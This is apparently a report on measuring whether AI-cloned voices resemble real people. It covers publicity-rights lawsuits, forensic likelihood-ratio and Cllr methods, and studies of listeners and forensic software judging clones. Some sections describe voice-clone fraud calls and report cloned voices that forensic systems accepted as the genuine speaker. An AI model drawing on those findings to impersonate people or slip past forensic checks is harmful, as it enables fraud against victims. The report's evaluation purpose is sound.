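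In July 2025 a federal court in New York let the actors' contract and right-of-publicity claims continue but dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) reports that the court dismissed the copyright claims about outputs that mimicked the actors' voices but let the actors amend their claims about training. That October, the actors were still opposing a motion to dismiss one claim, as Pollock Cohen's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025) shows.

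### Matching the task to the harm

None of these rules prescribes a listening test. The proposal here is to choose the task by asking what a listener has to think for the harm to happen. For misappropriation, meaning the unauthorised use of someone's identity for gain, the argument has four premises:

1. Misappropriation takes the value that a person's identity has for an audience.
2. A voice carries that value only to listeners who connect it with the person.
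3. Only listeners who already know the voice can make that connection from the sound alone.
4. The audience hears the product without a recording of the person to compare it with.

If these claims are true, the judges should be familiar listeners, and they should hear the candidate voice alone and say who it reminds them of. Strangers comparing two clips could mislead the tester by confusing two people whom no fan would confuse, or by missing a likeness that fans hear at once.

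The first premise follows Noonan, who asked why the agency had approached Midler if her voice had no value to it. That premise leaves out people like Lehrman and Sage, who earn a living from voices that the public can't name. If a company clones such a voice without permission, the actor can lose work even though no customer recognises whose voice it is. A records check is the right test for this kind of unauthorised cloning.

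The second premise holds even though people who have never heard of Waits can enjoy a gravelly voice, because any gravelly singer could give them the same enjoyment. The third premise fails when something besides the voice points to the person. Altman's "her" post could have led people to think of Johansson even if they barely knew her voice. If a company plans to advertise a voice with such a hint, it should run a second test that includes the hint. The fourth premise holds for most advertisements and assistants, but not for a website that puts the original and the imitation side by side.

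Open naming still doesn't show whether the listener believes the named person was involved. Under the instruction in *Waits*, jurors had to decide whether people thought Waits was performing. That question makes little sense for a chatbot, since nobody imagines Johansson answering millions of users in person, but listeners could mistakenly think that she recorded the voice or licensed it. Greene's former colleague asked him about this, and Pesca assumed that Google had paid. After a judge names someone, the tester should ask whether the judge thinks the voice was made from that person's recordings, and whether the judge thinks the person agreed to it.

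Different questions about the same voice can produce very different results. Suppose 100 listeners who know an actor's voice hear a candidate voice. If 45 name the actor, 20 think the developer used the actor's recordings and 12 wrongly think the actor agreed, then "45% recognised the actor" and "12% were misled about the actor's consent" are both correct. A report that gives only one of these figures omits information that a court or a developer might need.

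Fraud requires a different task. A caller who clones a son's voice to get money from his mother will normally claim to be the son, so she has to decide whether to believe the caller rather than work out whose voice it resembles. The harm occurs if she believes the caller and sends the money. The test should therefore state the claimed identity and ask whether the judge accepts it. This is close to a same-or-different task for a bank employee who can play an earlier call from the customer, but the mother has to compare the voice with her memory of her son's.

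Asking judges to name a voice without context could badly understate the risk of fraud. A parent might not recognize a mediocre clone of their son without context, yet believe it when the caller sounds frightened and claims to be him. Telling judges whom to expect would spoil a test for misappropriation, but it suits a test for fraud because the criminal tells the victim who is calling. Asking whether the voice is real or AI-generated is also useful, because a parent who notices that it is synthetic will probably hang up.

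### Borrowing a style without deceiving anyone

A test based on mistaken belief may let companies exploit a star openly. The Doritos commercial copied Waits's voice, and its script echoed the rhyming wordplay of "Step Right Up", his 1976 parody of advertising. If the agency had kept the script but hired a singer whom nobody could mistake for Waits, listeners might still have thought of him, and the chips might have gained some of his appeal. A tester who counted only people who believed the singer was Waits would have counted no one.

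One reply is that a singer doesn't own a style. If Waits could stop others from singing in a growl over a jazz band, the first successful performer in any genre could shut out later performers. Waits's own lawyer agreed at trial that the law does not protect style. The same reasoning would prevent one radio presenter from claiming the relaxed, chatty delivery that many presenters share.

The objection is still a good reason to record who the voice reminds judges of, even when nobody is deceived. Frito-Lay's experts testified that people recognise a voice more easily when the style is similar too. The appeals court found no legal basis for separating a voice's distinctiveness from how easily people identify it, but a tester can try to separate voice from style. The candidate voice could read a weather forecast, and a control voice could perform the wordplay. If judges name Waits for the wordplay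 in either voice but never for the forecast, the style is probably responsible. If they also name him for the forecast, the voice itself is a problem that a new script won't fix.

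## How does forensic voice comparison measure evidence and error?

Criminal courts have long had to decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker. Typically, one recording is of someone whose identity is disputed, such as an intercepted phone call, and the other is of a known person, such as a police interview with the suspect. An expert compares them and tells the court how strongly they indicate one speaker or two. Because a mistake can help convict an innocent person, forensic scientists have developed ways to express the strength of this evidence as a number and to check how reliable it is.

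### Trained listening and automatic systems

Robson and McDougall, writing for barristers in *Counsel* magazine, describe two methods that phoneticians (specialists in speech sounds) use together. In auditory comparison, the expert listens to both recordings, transcribes the pronunciation in a phonetic alphabet and notes where the vowels, consonants, intonation, rhythm and voice quality agree or differ. The expert also considers how common each feature is, because a shared feature is stronger evidence when it is rare. In acoustic analysis, the expert measures pitch, resonance and duration from images of the sound. Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal ruled in 2002 that prosecutors could not use auditory analysis without acoustic analysis to support it. The English court declined to adopt that rule in 2008.

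Automatic speaker recognition leaves the comparison to software, although a person still chooses and prepares the recordings. The E3 Forensic Speech Science System (E3FS3), developed at Aston University with several partners, is a good example because its developers have published both its workings and its errors. Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022), in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, describe a process that goes roughly as follows:

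1. A person removes other speakers, sudden noises and long silences from each recording.
2. A neural network converts each recording into a speaker embedding.
3. A statistical model keeps the differences between embeddings that help to separate speakers and suppresses those that come from the phone line or the room.
4. A second model produces a score for how much better one speaker explains the two embeddings than two speakers would.
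5. A calibration model converts the score into a likelihood ratio.

The score in step 4 is more informative than the cosine similarity in Greene's complaint because it accounts for how unusual the voices are as well as how similar they are.

### What a likelihood ratio means

Experts report their conclusions in several ways. A guide from OSAC, a US body that drafts forensic standards, lists probability scales, statements of support, and likelihood ratios in words or numbers. A numerical likelihood ratio is

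LR = (probability of the evidence if one speaker made both recordings) / (probability of the evidence if two different speakers made them).

A ratio above 1 favours one speaker, a ratio below 1 favours two, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither.

Suppose that 80% of same-speaker pairs match as closely as the two recordings in a case. If only 1% of pairs of different men match that closely, the likelihood ratio is 80. But if the caller must have been one of a few men of the same age from the same village, perhaps 20% of pairs of different men from that group match that closely. The ratio then falls to 4, so the same similarity is much weaker evidence.

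The men in the second half of the comparison are the relevant population, the people the unknown speaker would have come from if the suspect is innocent. In *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (2021), Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues say this population can be a large group, a small group or one other person. They recommend that experts tell the court which population they chose, because changing the population changes the question the ratio is used to answer.

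The strength of the evidence also depends on how typical the voice is. Suppose men's average pitch follows a bell curve centred on 120 Hz, with a standard deviation of 20 Hz, and one man's average varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 5 Hz. If both recordings average 120 Hz, the likelihood ratio is only about 3, because many men speak at that pitch. If both average 160 Hz, they match no more closely, but the ratio is about 18 because that pitch is rarer. In a population of high-voiced men centred on 160 Hz, with a standard deviation of only 5 Hz, the same two 160 Hz recordings would give a ratio of about 1.2, which is almost no evidence.

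A likelihood ratio is not the probability that the suspect is the speaker. To get that probability, the court also needs the odds before it heard the voice evidence:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds.

If the suspect is one of 1,001 men who could equally well have made the call, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. A likelihood ratio of 80 raises them to 80 to 1,000, or a probability of about 7%. Taking the ratio to mean that the suspect is 80 times more likely to be guilty than innocent is a mistake that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

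### Calibration

Different models give different raw scores to the same voices. In a clinical study, *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, researchers cloned patients' voices before major tongue surgery and compared the clones with the patients' own speech. The average cosine similarity was 0.93 with one model, 0.97 with another and 0.81 with a third. For one patient, the three scores were 0.83, 0.96 and 0.50.

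Calibration gives the scores a common meaning. The tester runs the system on many pairs whose true status is known and fits a formula that turns scores into likelihood ratios. E3FS3 uses logistic regression, which fits a straight line:

log₁₀ LR = a + b × score.

If the fitted values were a = −1 and b = 0.5, a score of 2 would give a likelihood ratio of 1 and a score of 4 would give a ratio of 10. An error in a makes every ratio too high or every ratio too low, while an error in b makes the ratios too extreme or too close to 1. In a well-calibrated system, a ratio of 10 occurs about ten times as often for same-speaker pairs as for different-speaker pairs.

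Calibration cannot restore information that the score left out, so Morrison and colleagues want scores that reflect both similarity and typicality. Any measure of similarity alone would give the two perfectly matched pairs in the pitch example the same score, and no calibration formula could convert that score to a ratio of 3 for one pair and 18 for the other.

### The equal error rate

The simplest way to test a system is to choose a cutoff score, call everything above it "same speaker" and count the mistakes. Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but increases misses. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the cutoff where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate.

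Suppose same-speaker pairs score 3 on average and different-speaker pairs score 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. At a cutoff of 1.5, the system misses 6.7% of matches and raises a false alarm for 6.7% of non-matches, so its equal error rate (EER) is 6.7%. If a laboratory instead sets the cutoff at 3, the system misses half of all matches and raises a false alarm for about one in 740 non-matches. The EER is still 6.7%, because whoever calculates it uses the correct answers to find the cutoff where the two error rates are equal. Basu and colleagues criticise the measure for this reason.

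Counting mistakes at any cutoff also ignores how strong each answer was. Ratios of 2 and 2,000 can both count as "same speaker", but if the speakers are different, the second could do much more damage in court.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, penalises a system according to how misleading each ratio is. The formula is

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs].

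Suppose a system compares two same-speaker pairs and gets ratios of 8 and 1/2, then compares two different-speaker pairs and gets 1/4 and 1/16.

| True status | Likelihood ratio | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 8 | log₂(1 + 1/8) = 0.170 |
| Same speaker | 1/2 | log₂(1 + 2) = 1.585 |
| Different speakers | 1/4 | log₂(1 + 1/4) = 0.322 |
| Different speakers | 1/16 | log₂(1 + 1/16) = 0.087 |

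The average cost is 0.877 for the same-speaker pairs and 0.205 for the different-speaker pairs, so Cllr is (0.877 + 0.205) / 2, or about 0.54. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from the ratio of 1/2, the only one that supports the wrong conclusion. If the system had returned 1/1000 for that pair instead, Cllr would have been about 2.64.

A system that always gave a likelihood ratio of 1 would have a Cllr of 1, because log₂(1 + 1) = 1. Its output would be uninformative but never misleading. A system with a Cllr above 1 performs worse than this, usually because it is poorly calibrated.

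### How to read a Tippett plot

Forensic scientists also draw a Tippett plot, because a single number cannot show what kind of mistakes a system makes. The horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 appears at 0. The curve that rises to the right shows the share of same-speaker pairs with a ratio at or below each value, and the curve that rises to the left shows the share of different-speaker pairs at or above it.

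At a ratio of 1 on the plot, the height of the same-speaker curve is the miss rate and the height of the different-speaker curve is the false-alarm rate. In the four-pair example, the miss rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is zero. The height at which the curves cross is the EER. If they cross well to the right of 1, the ratios are generally too high, and if they cross well to the left, the ratios are generally too low.

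Morrison and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data. Before calibration, the curves are too steep and too far to the right, and Cllr is 1.068. After calibration, the curves cross near 1 and Cllr drops to 0.698. The EER would hardly change, because calibration shifts and stretches the ratios without changing their order.

The plot also helps catch mistakes in a particular case. If the test pairs gave ratios between 1/1000 and 100 and the case recordings give a ratio of 10,000, Morrison and colleagues would suspect that the test data do not match the case.

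### How laboratories validate a system

The 2021 consensus came out of a 2019 meeting of twelve specialists, including researchers, forensic practitioners and legal experts. It covers how to judge whether a system that produces numerical likelihood ratios is good enough for a particular case. A system that works well on clear studio speech may fail on a noisy phone call. Robson and McDougall report that automatic systems perform badly on whispered speech but fairly well on regional accents.

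The test recordings should therefore come from the relevant population and reproduce the conditions of the case, including any mismatch between the two recordings. If the disputed recording is a phone call and the known one is an interview in an echoing room, each test pair should contain one of each. No test speaker should appear in the training or calibration data. The expert has to judge whether the data match the case well enough, and should tell the court that this is a subjective judgment. An expert who can't find suitable data should not go ahead with the comparison.

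The consensus sets a low bar for accuracy. Its only threshold for Cllr is 1, because any well-calibrated system below that provides some useful information. A court can combine weak evidence. For example, three independent items with likelihood ratios of 3 give a combined ratio of 27. But this reasoning only holds if the court has other evidence and receives the ratio itself rather than a verdict of "match" or "no match".

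In the 2026 conference abstracts of IAFPA (2026), the international association for forensic phonetics, Cenceschi, Meluzzi and Dani argue that Italian experts rarely have data from a representative reference population, because accents vary so much across the country. They say that many experts rely on software alone and give courts precise numbers with weak foundations. They prefer structured expert judgment, with conclusions on a verbal scale. Under the consensus, an expert in this position should not use the system, so the two sides agree about the danger but disagree about what to do next. Switching to a human expert only helps if somebody has tested the expert.

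In June 2025, ISO published ISO 21043-4, a general standard for interpreting forensic evidence (ISO, 2025). It applies to every forensic discipline, whether an opinion comes directly from human judgment or through a statistical model. In a keynote abstract on Odyssey 2026's *Keynote Speakers* (2026) page, Daniel Ramos of the Autonomous University of Madrid described forensic speaker recognition as strongly aligned with the standard. But Kelly and Alexander, whose company makes the forensic software VOCALISE, said in their IAFPA abstract that automatic speaker recognition still has no unified standards of its own, that the European guidelines of 2015 need updating, and that the closure of OSAC's speaker recognition group had held back work in the United States.

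### How accurate is E3FS3?

The researchers tested E3FS3 on recordings designed to match a real Australian case. One recording in each pair simulated a landline call with background voices, and the other simulated an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. The full recordings lasted 46 seconds and 126 seconds. The system's Cllr was 0.21 on a test set of 111 same-speaker pairs and 9,720 different-speaker pairs from 61 men.

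Basu and colleagues then cut the recordings to about 15 seconds and used only 61 pairs, so that people could do the same test. Cllr doubled to 0.42. The likelihood ratios ranged from about 1/1000 to 750. With a cutoff at a ratio of 1, the system classified 87% of the pairs correctly, and no untrained listener scored as high.

An accuracy of 87% means about eight mistakes in 61 pairs. With so few pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 76% to 93%. The system also benefited from calibration data recorded under the same conditions as the test, which the consensus recommends but a laboratory may not have. The people who built E3FS3 helped to run the study, although they used a public dataset that other groups have used to test their systems.

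A system that gets about one pair in eight wrong can still produce useful evidence, because a well-calibrated system usually returns modest likelihood ratios when a pair is hard to judge. Someone told only "same speaker" would not know when the evidence was weak.

### How often are trained phoneticians wrong?

Trained phoneticians don't have a single error rate. Basu and colleagues cite two comparisons between automatic systems and practitioners using auditory and acoustic methods, but don't give the figures. In one, the practitioners made classification errors as often as the automatic system. In the other, they achieved a lower equal error rate (EER) than the system. Both comparisons come from Basu and colleagues' review of evaluations that the US standards institute NIST ran in 2010 and 2012, and automatic systems have improved a great deal since then.

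The tests were also small. Most participants in the 2010 round judged only 15 pairs, which NIST had chosen for their difficulty. An expert who makes one mistake in 15 has an observed error rate of about 7%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%.

Famous successes are weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. In 1979 the phonetician Stanley Ellis listened to a tape from a man claiming to be the serial killer known as the Yorkshire Ripper, and placed his accent in the Sunderland area. DNA later identified the hoaxer, who had lived there all his life. But this was only one case, and placing an accent is a different task from comparing two speakers.

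Some experts have testified without empirical evidence that their analysis was valid or reliable. *Empirical test of the performance of an acoustic-phonetic approach* (Enzinger and Morrison, 2017) discusses one example, a 2012 case in New South Wales in which the expert combined listening with acoustic measurements and images of the sound.

Specialists disagree about how to fix this. Kirchhuebel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, propose testing the competence of the individual expert, since the expert carries out the method. Morrison objected, and in their reply, *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023), they accuse him of accepting only one way to show that a method is valid. Competence tests make sense if two phoneticians with the same training can have very different error rates. But an expert can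 do far fewer comparisons than software, which can do thousands overnight, so the expert's error rate will always be less certain.

### What happens with cloned voices?

The usual likelihood ratio compares "the suspect said this" with "someone else from the population said this", but the recording could also be a synthetic clone of the suspect's voice. Suppose again that 80% of same-speaker pairs match as closely as the recordings in a case, compared with 1% of different-speaker pairs and 60% of pairs in which one recording is a clone of the other speaker. The match is strong evidence that the recording is of the suspect rather than someone else (80/1 = 80), but almost no evidence that it is of the suspect rather than a clone (80/60 ≈ 1.3).

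Recent tests suggest that this is a real problem, although most are small. Roegner, Werner and Braun (2026), in *Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?*, made 60 clones of one German speaker and compared them with his genuine recordings in commercial forensic software. Overall, the software judged the clone and the man to be different speakers in 81% of 300 comparisons, but the result depended heavily on the method:

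| Clones made with | One genuine recording at a time | Four genuine recordings combined |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model (ElevenLabs) | 100% judged different | 50% judged different |
| Open-source model (Zonos) | 90% judged different | 0% judged different |

The software was more likely to accept a clone as the man himself when it had more of his genuine speech. One explanation is that the combined recordings represented his voice more completely, and the clones matched that fuller representation. The percentages come from only one speaker, so they are a poor guide to other voices.

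*Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (2025) tested an older system that Argentine forensic laboratories use, on recordings of 12 public figures. The equal error rate (EER) was 6% when both recordings were genuine and 20% when one was a clone. The paper doesn't state whether a match between a clone and its source counted as a success or a failure, so the 20% shows that clones disrupted the system but not in which direction.

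In another IAFPA abstract, Gerlach, Sagasti and Alexander describe cloning the voices of seven British English speakers with an open-source model and scoring the clones in VOCALISE. For the one speaker whose results they show, the clones' scores largely overlapped with those of his genuine recordings. They recommend checking for deepfakes in every forensic analysis. Their company sells a deepfake detector, but the Argentine study also advises screening recordings first.

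Phonetic detail may help with the screening. *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (2025) found that some measurements of individual speech sounds were effective at identifying deepfakes, while some measurements of the voice as a whole were of little use. Gibb-Reid, Wormald and Hughes, also at IAFPA, found that text-to-speech systems tended to shift speakers towards a standard southern British or American accent. A clone of a Yorkshire speaker's voice might therefore pass an automatic comparison but use vowels that the speaker would not.

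### What carries over to likeness testing

The forensic rule about matching conditions applies to any software that a red team uses to estimate likeness. In an IAFPA abstract, Milne, Driscoll and Lawrie-Munro of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police describe making synthetic versions of recordings from 426 speakers. Scores from comparisons between real and synthetic speech fell in a narrower range than scores from comparisons between real recordings, though different microphones and phone lines affected both in a similar way. A formula calibrated on human voices could therefore give the wrong result for a candidate voice. This report proposes calibrating and testing the software on synthetic voices, in the styles and on the devices that the product will use.

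A likeness test also needs a defined population from which to draw control voices. For the NotebookLM voice, that would be American men who present podcasts for a living. If the control voices came from all adult men, almost any relaxed American presenter would sound unusually close to Greene.

Forensic science also offers a way to grade the evidence. A tester could adapt it by dividing the percentage of familiar listeners who name the target person when they hear the candidate voice by the percentage who name that person when they hear control voices. If 40% name the target for the candidate and 5% for the controls, the ratio is 8. Results of 4% and 0.5% would give the same ratio, even though far fewer people would hear the target in the candidate voice, so the tester should report both percentages along with the ratio.

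A likeness test needs a different definition of error from the one used in forensic voice comparison. Roegner and colleagues counted "different speakers" as the correct answer for a clone, because the man whose voice was cloned had not spoken the words. In a likeness test, a clone that sounds exactly like him is the harm the tester is looking for.

The same problem arises with human soundalikes. If a laboratory had compared Ula Hedwig's singing in the Ford commercial with a recording of Bette Midler, a perfect system would have correctly reported overwhelming evidence of two different singers. The commercial would have been cleared, even though it fooled many of Hedwig's own friends. A less accurate system might have flagged the voices as similar enough for somebody to listen to them.

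## How accurate are listeners, and how much do they differ?

Researchers have tested how well untrained listeners can judge whether two recordings are of the same speaker, a question with a right answer. Their accuracy depends heavily on the recordings, and some listeners do far better than others on the same recordings.

### Listeners compared with a forensic system

Basu and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge in court could compare voices as well as forensic software. Because judges are well educated, the researchers recruited only people with university degrees: 53 Australians, 61 North Americans and 55 Spanish speakers. All the listeners heard the same 61 pairs of poor-quality recordings of Australian men, which the researchers also ran through the forensic software, E3FS3. In 31 pairs, both recordings were of the same man, made about a week or more apart. The other 30 pairs were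 recordings of two different men.

For each pair of recordings, listeners entered a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the properties of the voices were if one man had made both recordings than if two men had, or the reverse. Anyone who had no opinion entered 1. The researchers could then calculate a Cllr for each listener, as they did for the system.

The system's Cllr was 0.42, and the best listener's was 0.51. More than half of the English-speaking listeners and three-quarters of the Spanish speakers scored 1 or worse, so a system that always answered "no opinion" would have matched or beaten them.

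| Listeners | Number | Cllr of 1 or worse | Leaned towards "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 53 | 30 (57%) | 48 (91%) |
| North American | 61 | 33 (54%) | 57 (93%) |
| Spanish-speaking | 55 | 41 (75%) | 50 (91%) |

A listener "leaned towards different" if their likelihood ratios were lower on average than the system's. The system may have leaned slightly towards "same", which would inflate the last column, but Basu and colleagues concluded that this bias was too small to explain the result.

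A Cllr above 1 does not mean that a listener heard nothing useful. One listener entered 100 for almost every pair, changing only which hypothesis it supported, and scored 2.29. Another always entered 2 and scored 0.93. If a listener always enters the number n and is wrong in a share e of both kinds of pair, the score is

Cllr = (1 − e) × log₂(1 + 1/n) + e × log₂(1 + n).

With e = 0.34, the formula gives 2.27 for a listener who enters 100 and 0.92 for one who enters 2. The two listeners were therefore probably right equally often, about two-thirds of the time, but the first was much too confident. One of the paper's reviewers suggested calibrating the listeners' answers to correct this. The researchers declined because nobody calibrates a judge's impressions in court. A red team can calibrate the answers, or avoid the problem by asking listeners to answer "same" or "different".

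Listeners also predicted their own accuracy poorly. Most of the Australian listeners overestimated how many pairs they would get right, some by a wide margin. About half of them rated their ability lower after the test than before it, although nobody had told them their results. A red team therefore shouldn't choose judges by how they rate their own ability.

Another 57 North Americans saw the system's likelihood ratio for each pair before answering. They did better than those who only listened, but none had a better Cllr than the system alone, and the most accurate stayed close to its numbers. Judges who are shown a similarity score in a likeness test could also stay close to it, and the developer would then learn little from their answers about what they heard.

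### Clean recordings did not remove the lean

Basu and colleagues suspected that listeners leaned towards "different" because the recordings were poor, since a noisy phone call and an echoing interview make the same man sound like two people. In a 2023 follow-up study, they warned 53 new North American listeners about this effect beforehand. They also played clean versions of the recordings to 51 other North Americans and 55 Australians.

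The warning did not reduce listeners' tendency to answer "different". Clean sound made them more accurate, and the best Australian listener made only two mistakes in 58 pairs, compared with one by the system. But the tendency remained and may have grown, because false alarms fell more than misses did.

The sequel also describes experiments by the psychologist Nadine Lavan and colleagues, who gave listeners 30 short, clean clips and asked them to group the clips by speaker. The clips came from only two speakers, both unfamiliar to the listeners. The median listener made between 4 and 14 groups, depending on which two speakers they heard.

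If this tendency carries over to synthetic voices, a same-or-different test will understate how much a candidate voice resembles the target person's. A low rate of "same" answers would then be weaker evidence than it seems that the two voices sound different.

### How often do listeners accept a clone?

Two studies that asked listeners to compare real recordings with AI clones got considerably different results. Barrington and colleagues used 220 members of the public as speakers, while Tang and Groh used interviews and podcasts with 100 public figures. The table shows how often listeners answered "same".

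| Pair | Barrington and colleagues, median listener | Tang and Groh, all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two segments of one recording | not tested | 91% |
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two similar people | 11% | 26% |
| A real recording and a clone of someone else | 4% | 27% |

Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study differed widely, which the medians don't show. About 59% accepted every genuine match, but only 27% accepted every clone, and a quarter accepted 69% of the clones or fewer.

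Tang and Groh collected 124,876 answers on 9,800 pairs of recordings. In 8,100 of these pairs, one recording was a morph, made by mixing clones of two speakers. When the person in the real recording contributed 10% or less of the mixture, listeners answered "same" 24% of the time. This rose to 37% when that person contributed about half, and to 50% when they contributed more than 90%. The average answer changed gradually, so these data do not supply a natural limit for an acceptable likeness.

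### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the gap comes from the choice of statistic. The median listener in Barrington and colleagues' study answered "same" for 100% of the genuine matches, but a quarter of listeners did so for 85.7% or fewer, so the mean was at most about 96%. Using the mean reduces the gap for two recordings of one person from 31 percentage points to at most 27.

The biggest cause of the gap is probably how the two recordings were made. Barrington and colleagues' speakers answered prompts through one web application, probably in one sitting at the same microphone. Tang and Groh's speakers appeared in different interviews, with different rooms, equipment and moods. When Tang and Groh played two segments of one recording, the rate of "same" answers rose from 69% to 91%, which is most of the gap. *Aural and automatic forensic speaker recognition in mismatched conditions*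 also reports that listeners become less accurate when the recording conditions differ.

Recording conditions may also help explain why Barrington and colleagues' listeners were better at telling two people apart. If speakers record at home, their rooms and microphones differ as well as their voices. Some listeners said they used background noise as a clue, although the researchers found no significant effect of average noise levels on accuracy.

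The two studies also chose similar speakers differently. Tang and Groh paired speakers with similar accents, whereas Barrington and colleagues relied on similarity scores. Pairing by accent made accent a less useful clue, and accent was one of the clues that Barrington and colleagues' listeners mentioned most often, especially the most accurate listeners.

Careless answers are another possible cause. Barrington and colleagues dropped everyone who failed an attention check, whereas Tang and Groh excluded nobody. Random guessing pulls every rate towards 50%, which could help explain why Tang and Groh's rates are closer to 50%. But 91% of answers were correct when both segments came from one recording. Even if every wrong answer to those pairs was a guess, and half of all guesses were right by luck, only about 19% of answers were guesses. Removing that share from the other pairs would raise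 69% to about 73% and lower 26% to about 20%, so carelessness explains only a small part of the gap.

Clip length probably doesn't explain the difference. Tang and Groh's clips averaged 11.6 seconds and Barrington and colleagues' about 5.4, but in the second study listeners answered "same" more often for longer clips when the speaker matched.

The studies also used clones from different companies, ElevenLabs and Cartesia. To compare the clones fairly, each can be placed on its own study's scale, where 0% is the rate for two similar people and 100% is the rate for two genuine recordings of one person:

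- Barrington and colleagues: (83.3 − 11.1) / (100 − 11.1) = 81%
- Tang and Groh: (59 − 26) / (69 − 26) = 77%

By this measure the clones were about equally convincing. The comparison is rough because it mixes medians and averages, but it suggests that clone quality explains little of the difference between 83% and 59%.

This suggests that any same-or-different test should include genuine recordings of the target person, made on different occasions. Without them, a developer might be reassured that only 59% of listeners matched a candidate voice to an actor. If only 69% matched the actor's own recordings, the candidate would be almost as good a match as the actor.

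### Response bias

Response bias is a tendency to prefer one answer regardless of how the recordings sound. Two listeners can hear the same degree of similarity and give different answers because one requires a closer match before answering "same".

Suppose three listeners hear equally well. For each, perceived similarity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for same-speaker pairs and 0 for different-speaker pairs. They differ only in how much similarity they require before they judge a pair to be the same speaker.

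| Similarity required for "same" | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% |

Real listeners differ even more than this. *Speaker verification by inexperienced and experienced listeners vs. speaker verification system* (Kahn and colleagues, 2011) used the difficult pairs from NIST's 2010 evaluation. According to Basu and colleagues' review, individual miss rates ranged from 13% to 90% and false-alarm rates from 10% to 97%. The listener with 97% false alarms must have answered "same" to nearly everything. Overall error rates varied much less, from 34% to 56%, so a large part of the spread in misses and false alarms came from listeners favoring "same" or "different".

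A listener's tendency to answer "same" is fairly stable. Tang and Groh randomly split each person's trials into two halves, for 393 listeners with at least 30 trials each. For each half, they calculated how much more often the person answered "same" than other listeners did to the same pairs. The results for the two halves had a correlation of 0.72. A red team can therefore measure a judge's bias and allow for it. We propose the simplest way, which is to have every judge hear control voices as well as the candidate. A judge who answers "same" to everything will do so for the controls too, and will add nothing to the difference between the candidate's results and the controls'.

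The direction of the bias varies between studies. Basu and colleagues' listeners clearly favored answering "different", but Tang and Groh's were nearly balanced, with 31% misses and 26% false alarms on real recordings from different occasions. So correcting every likeness test by a fixed amount would be unsafe.

Bias toward one answer doesn't explain all of the variation. Basu and colleagues also cite a study by Hughes and colleagues in which listeners' equal error rates, which largely remove the effect of that bias, ranged from 13% to 67%. Some of this spread is probably chance, because rates above 50% are worse than guessing.

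### Some pairs fool almost everyone

Accuracy varies as much between pairs of voices as between listeners. In Kahn and colleagues' test, listeners judged different-speaker pairs correctly between 3% and 90% of the time, depending on the pair. For the lowest-scoring pair, nearly all of them thought the two speakers were the same person.

Tang and Groh did not select their pairs for difficulty, yet for 11.5% of the pairs of different real speakers, most listeners answered "same". The average false-alarm rate of 26% is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for any particular actor, which might be almost zero for someone with an unusual voice and 50% for someone who sounds like many others.

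### Familiarity, language and accent

Nearly all of these figures describe listeners comparing recordings of speakers they don't know. Recognising a familiar speaker is a different task, because the listener compares the voice with a long-term memory instead of another recording. Tang and Groh review research showing that people who know a speaker are less likely to mistake two recordings of that speaker for two people. An actor's fans might therefore recognise the actor in a candidate voice that speaks in an unusual style, where listeners who don't know the actor would hear a different person.

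In Tang and Groh's study, listeners correctly picked the first speaker's name from four options in about 22% of trials. A random guess had a one-in-four chance of being right, so some of these answers were lucky guesses, and the trials with correct answers cannot show how well familiar listeners perform.

Familiarity with the accent and the language also helps. In Basu and colleagues' first study, nine Australians scored better than the best North American, and the Spanish speakers did worst as a group. With clean recordings, the best Australian had a Cllr of 0.23 and the best North American 0.42.

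The evidence that familiarity with an accent makes listeners more accurate is weaker within one country. Hughes and colleagues tested British listeners on a standard southern English accent and found no correlation between how well people said they knew the accent and how accurate they were. People may be bad at reporting how familiar they are with an accent. In Basu and colleagues' study, 43 of 61 North Americans described themselves as "somewhat familiar" with Australian English, and the researchers doubted that so many were. A red team would do better to recruit judges by where they have lived than by how well they think they know an accent.

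Experience with voices may matter less. Kahn and colleagues found no significant difference between experienced and inexperienced listeners, but their test was so hard that anyone would have struggled to do well.

### One person can have many voices

The difference between 91% for segments of one recording and 69% for separate recordings is partly due to voices changing from day to day. People can also change their voices on purpose. For *Speech After Gender* (2024), Netzorg, Cote and colleagues recorded three trans-feminine voice teachers, who train others to change how their voices sound. Each teacher read the same sentences in up to 27 voices by setting pitch, resonance and vocal "weight" to low, medium or high.

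Six untrained listeners then judged whether pairs of clips came from the same speaker. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The three teachers judged each other's voices and were right 63% of the time. The more one speaker's two voices differed, the less likely listeners were to recognise them as the same person. When the difference was more than half the maximum possible, the untrained listeners consistently answered "different". The teachers, who knew how flexible a voice can be, did no better than chance on the most different pairs.

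Few people can change their voices this much, and three speakers are a tiny sample. But actors change their voices as part of their work. A candidate voice might closely resemble an actor's best-known role but sound nothing like the actor's interviews, so a tester who compares it only with the interviews could miss a likeness that the public would notice. When judges compare recordings, the tester should therefore give them several recordings of the target person, including the best-known performances.

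### Reliability and the noise ceiling

If a tester repeated a study with new listeners, would the same pairs come out as the most alike? Split-half reliability answers this without a second study. Tang and Groh calculated it as follows:

1. They divided their 1,290 listeners at random into two halves.
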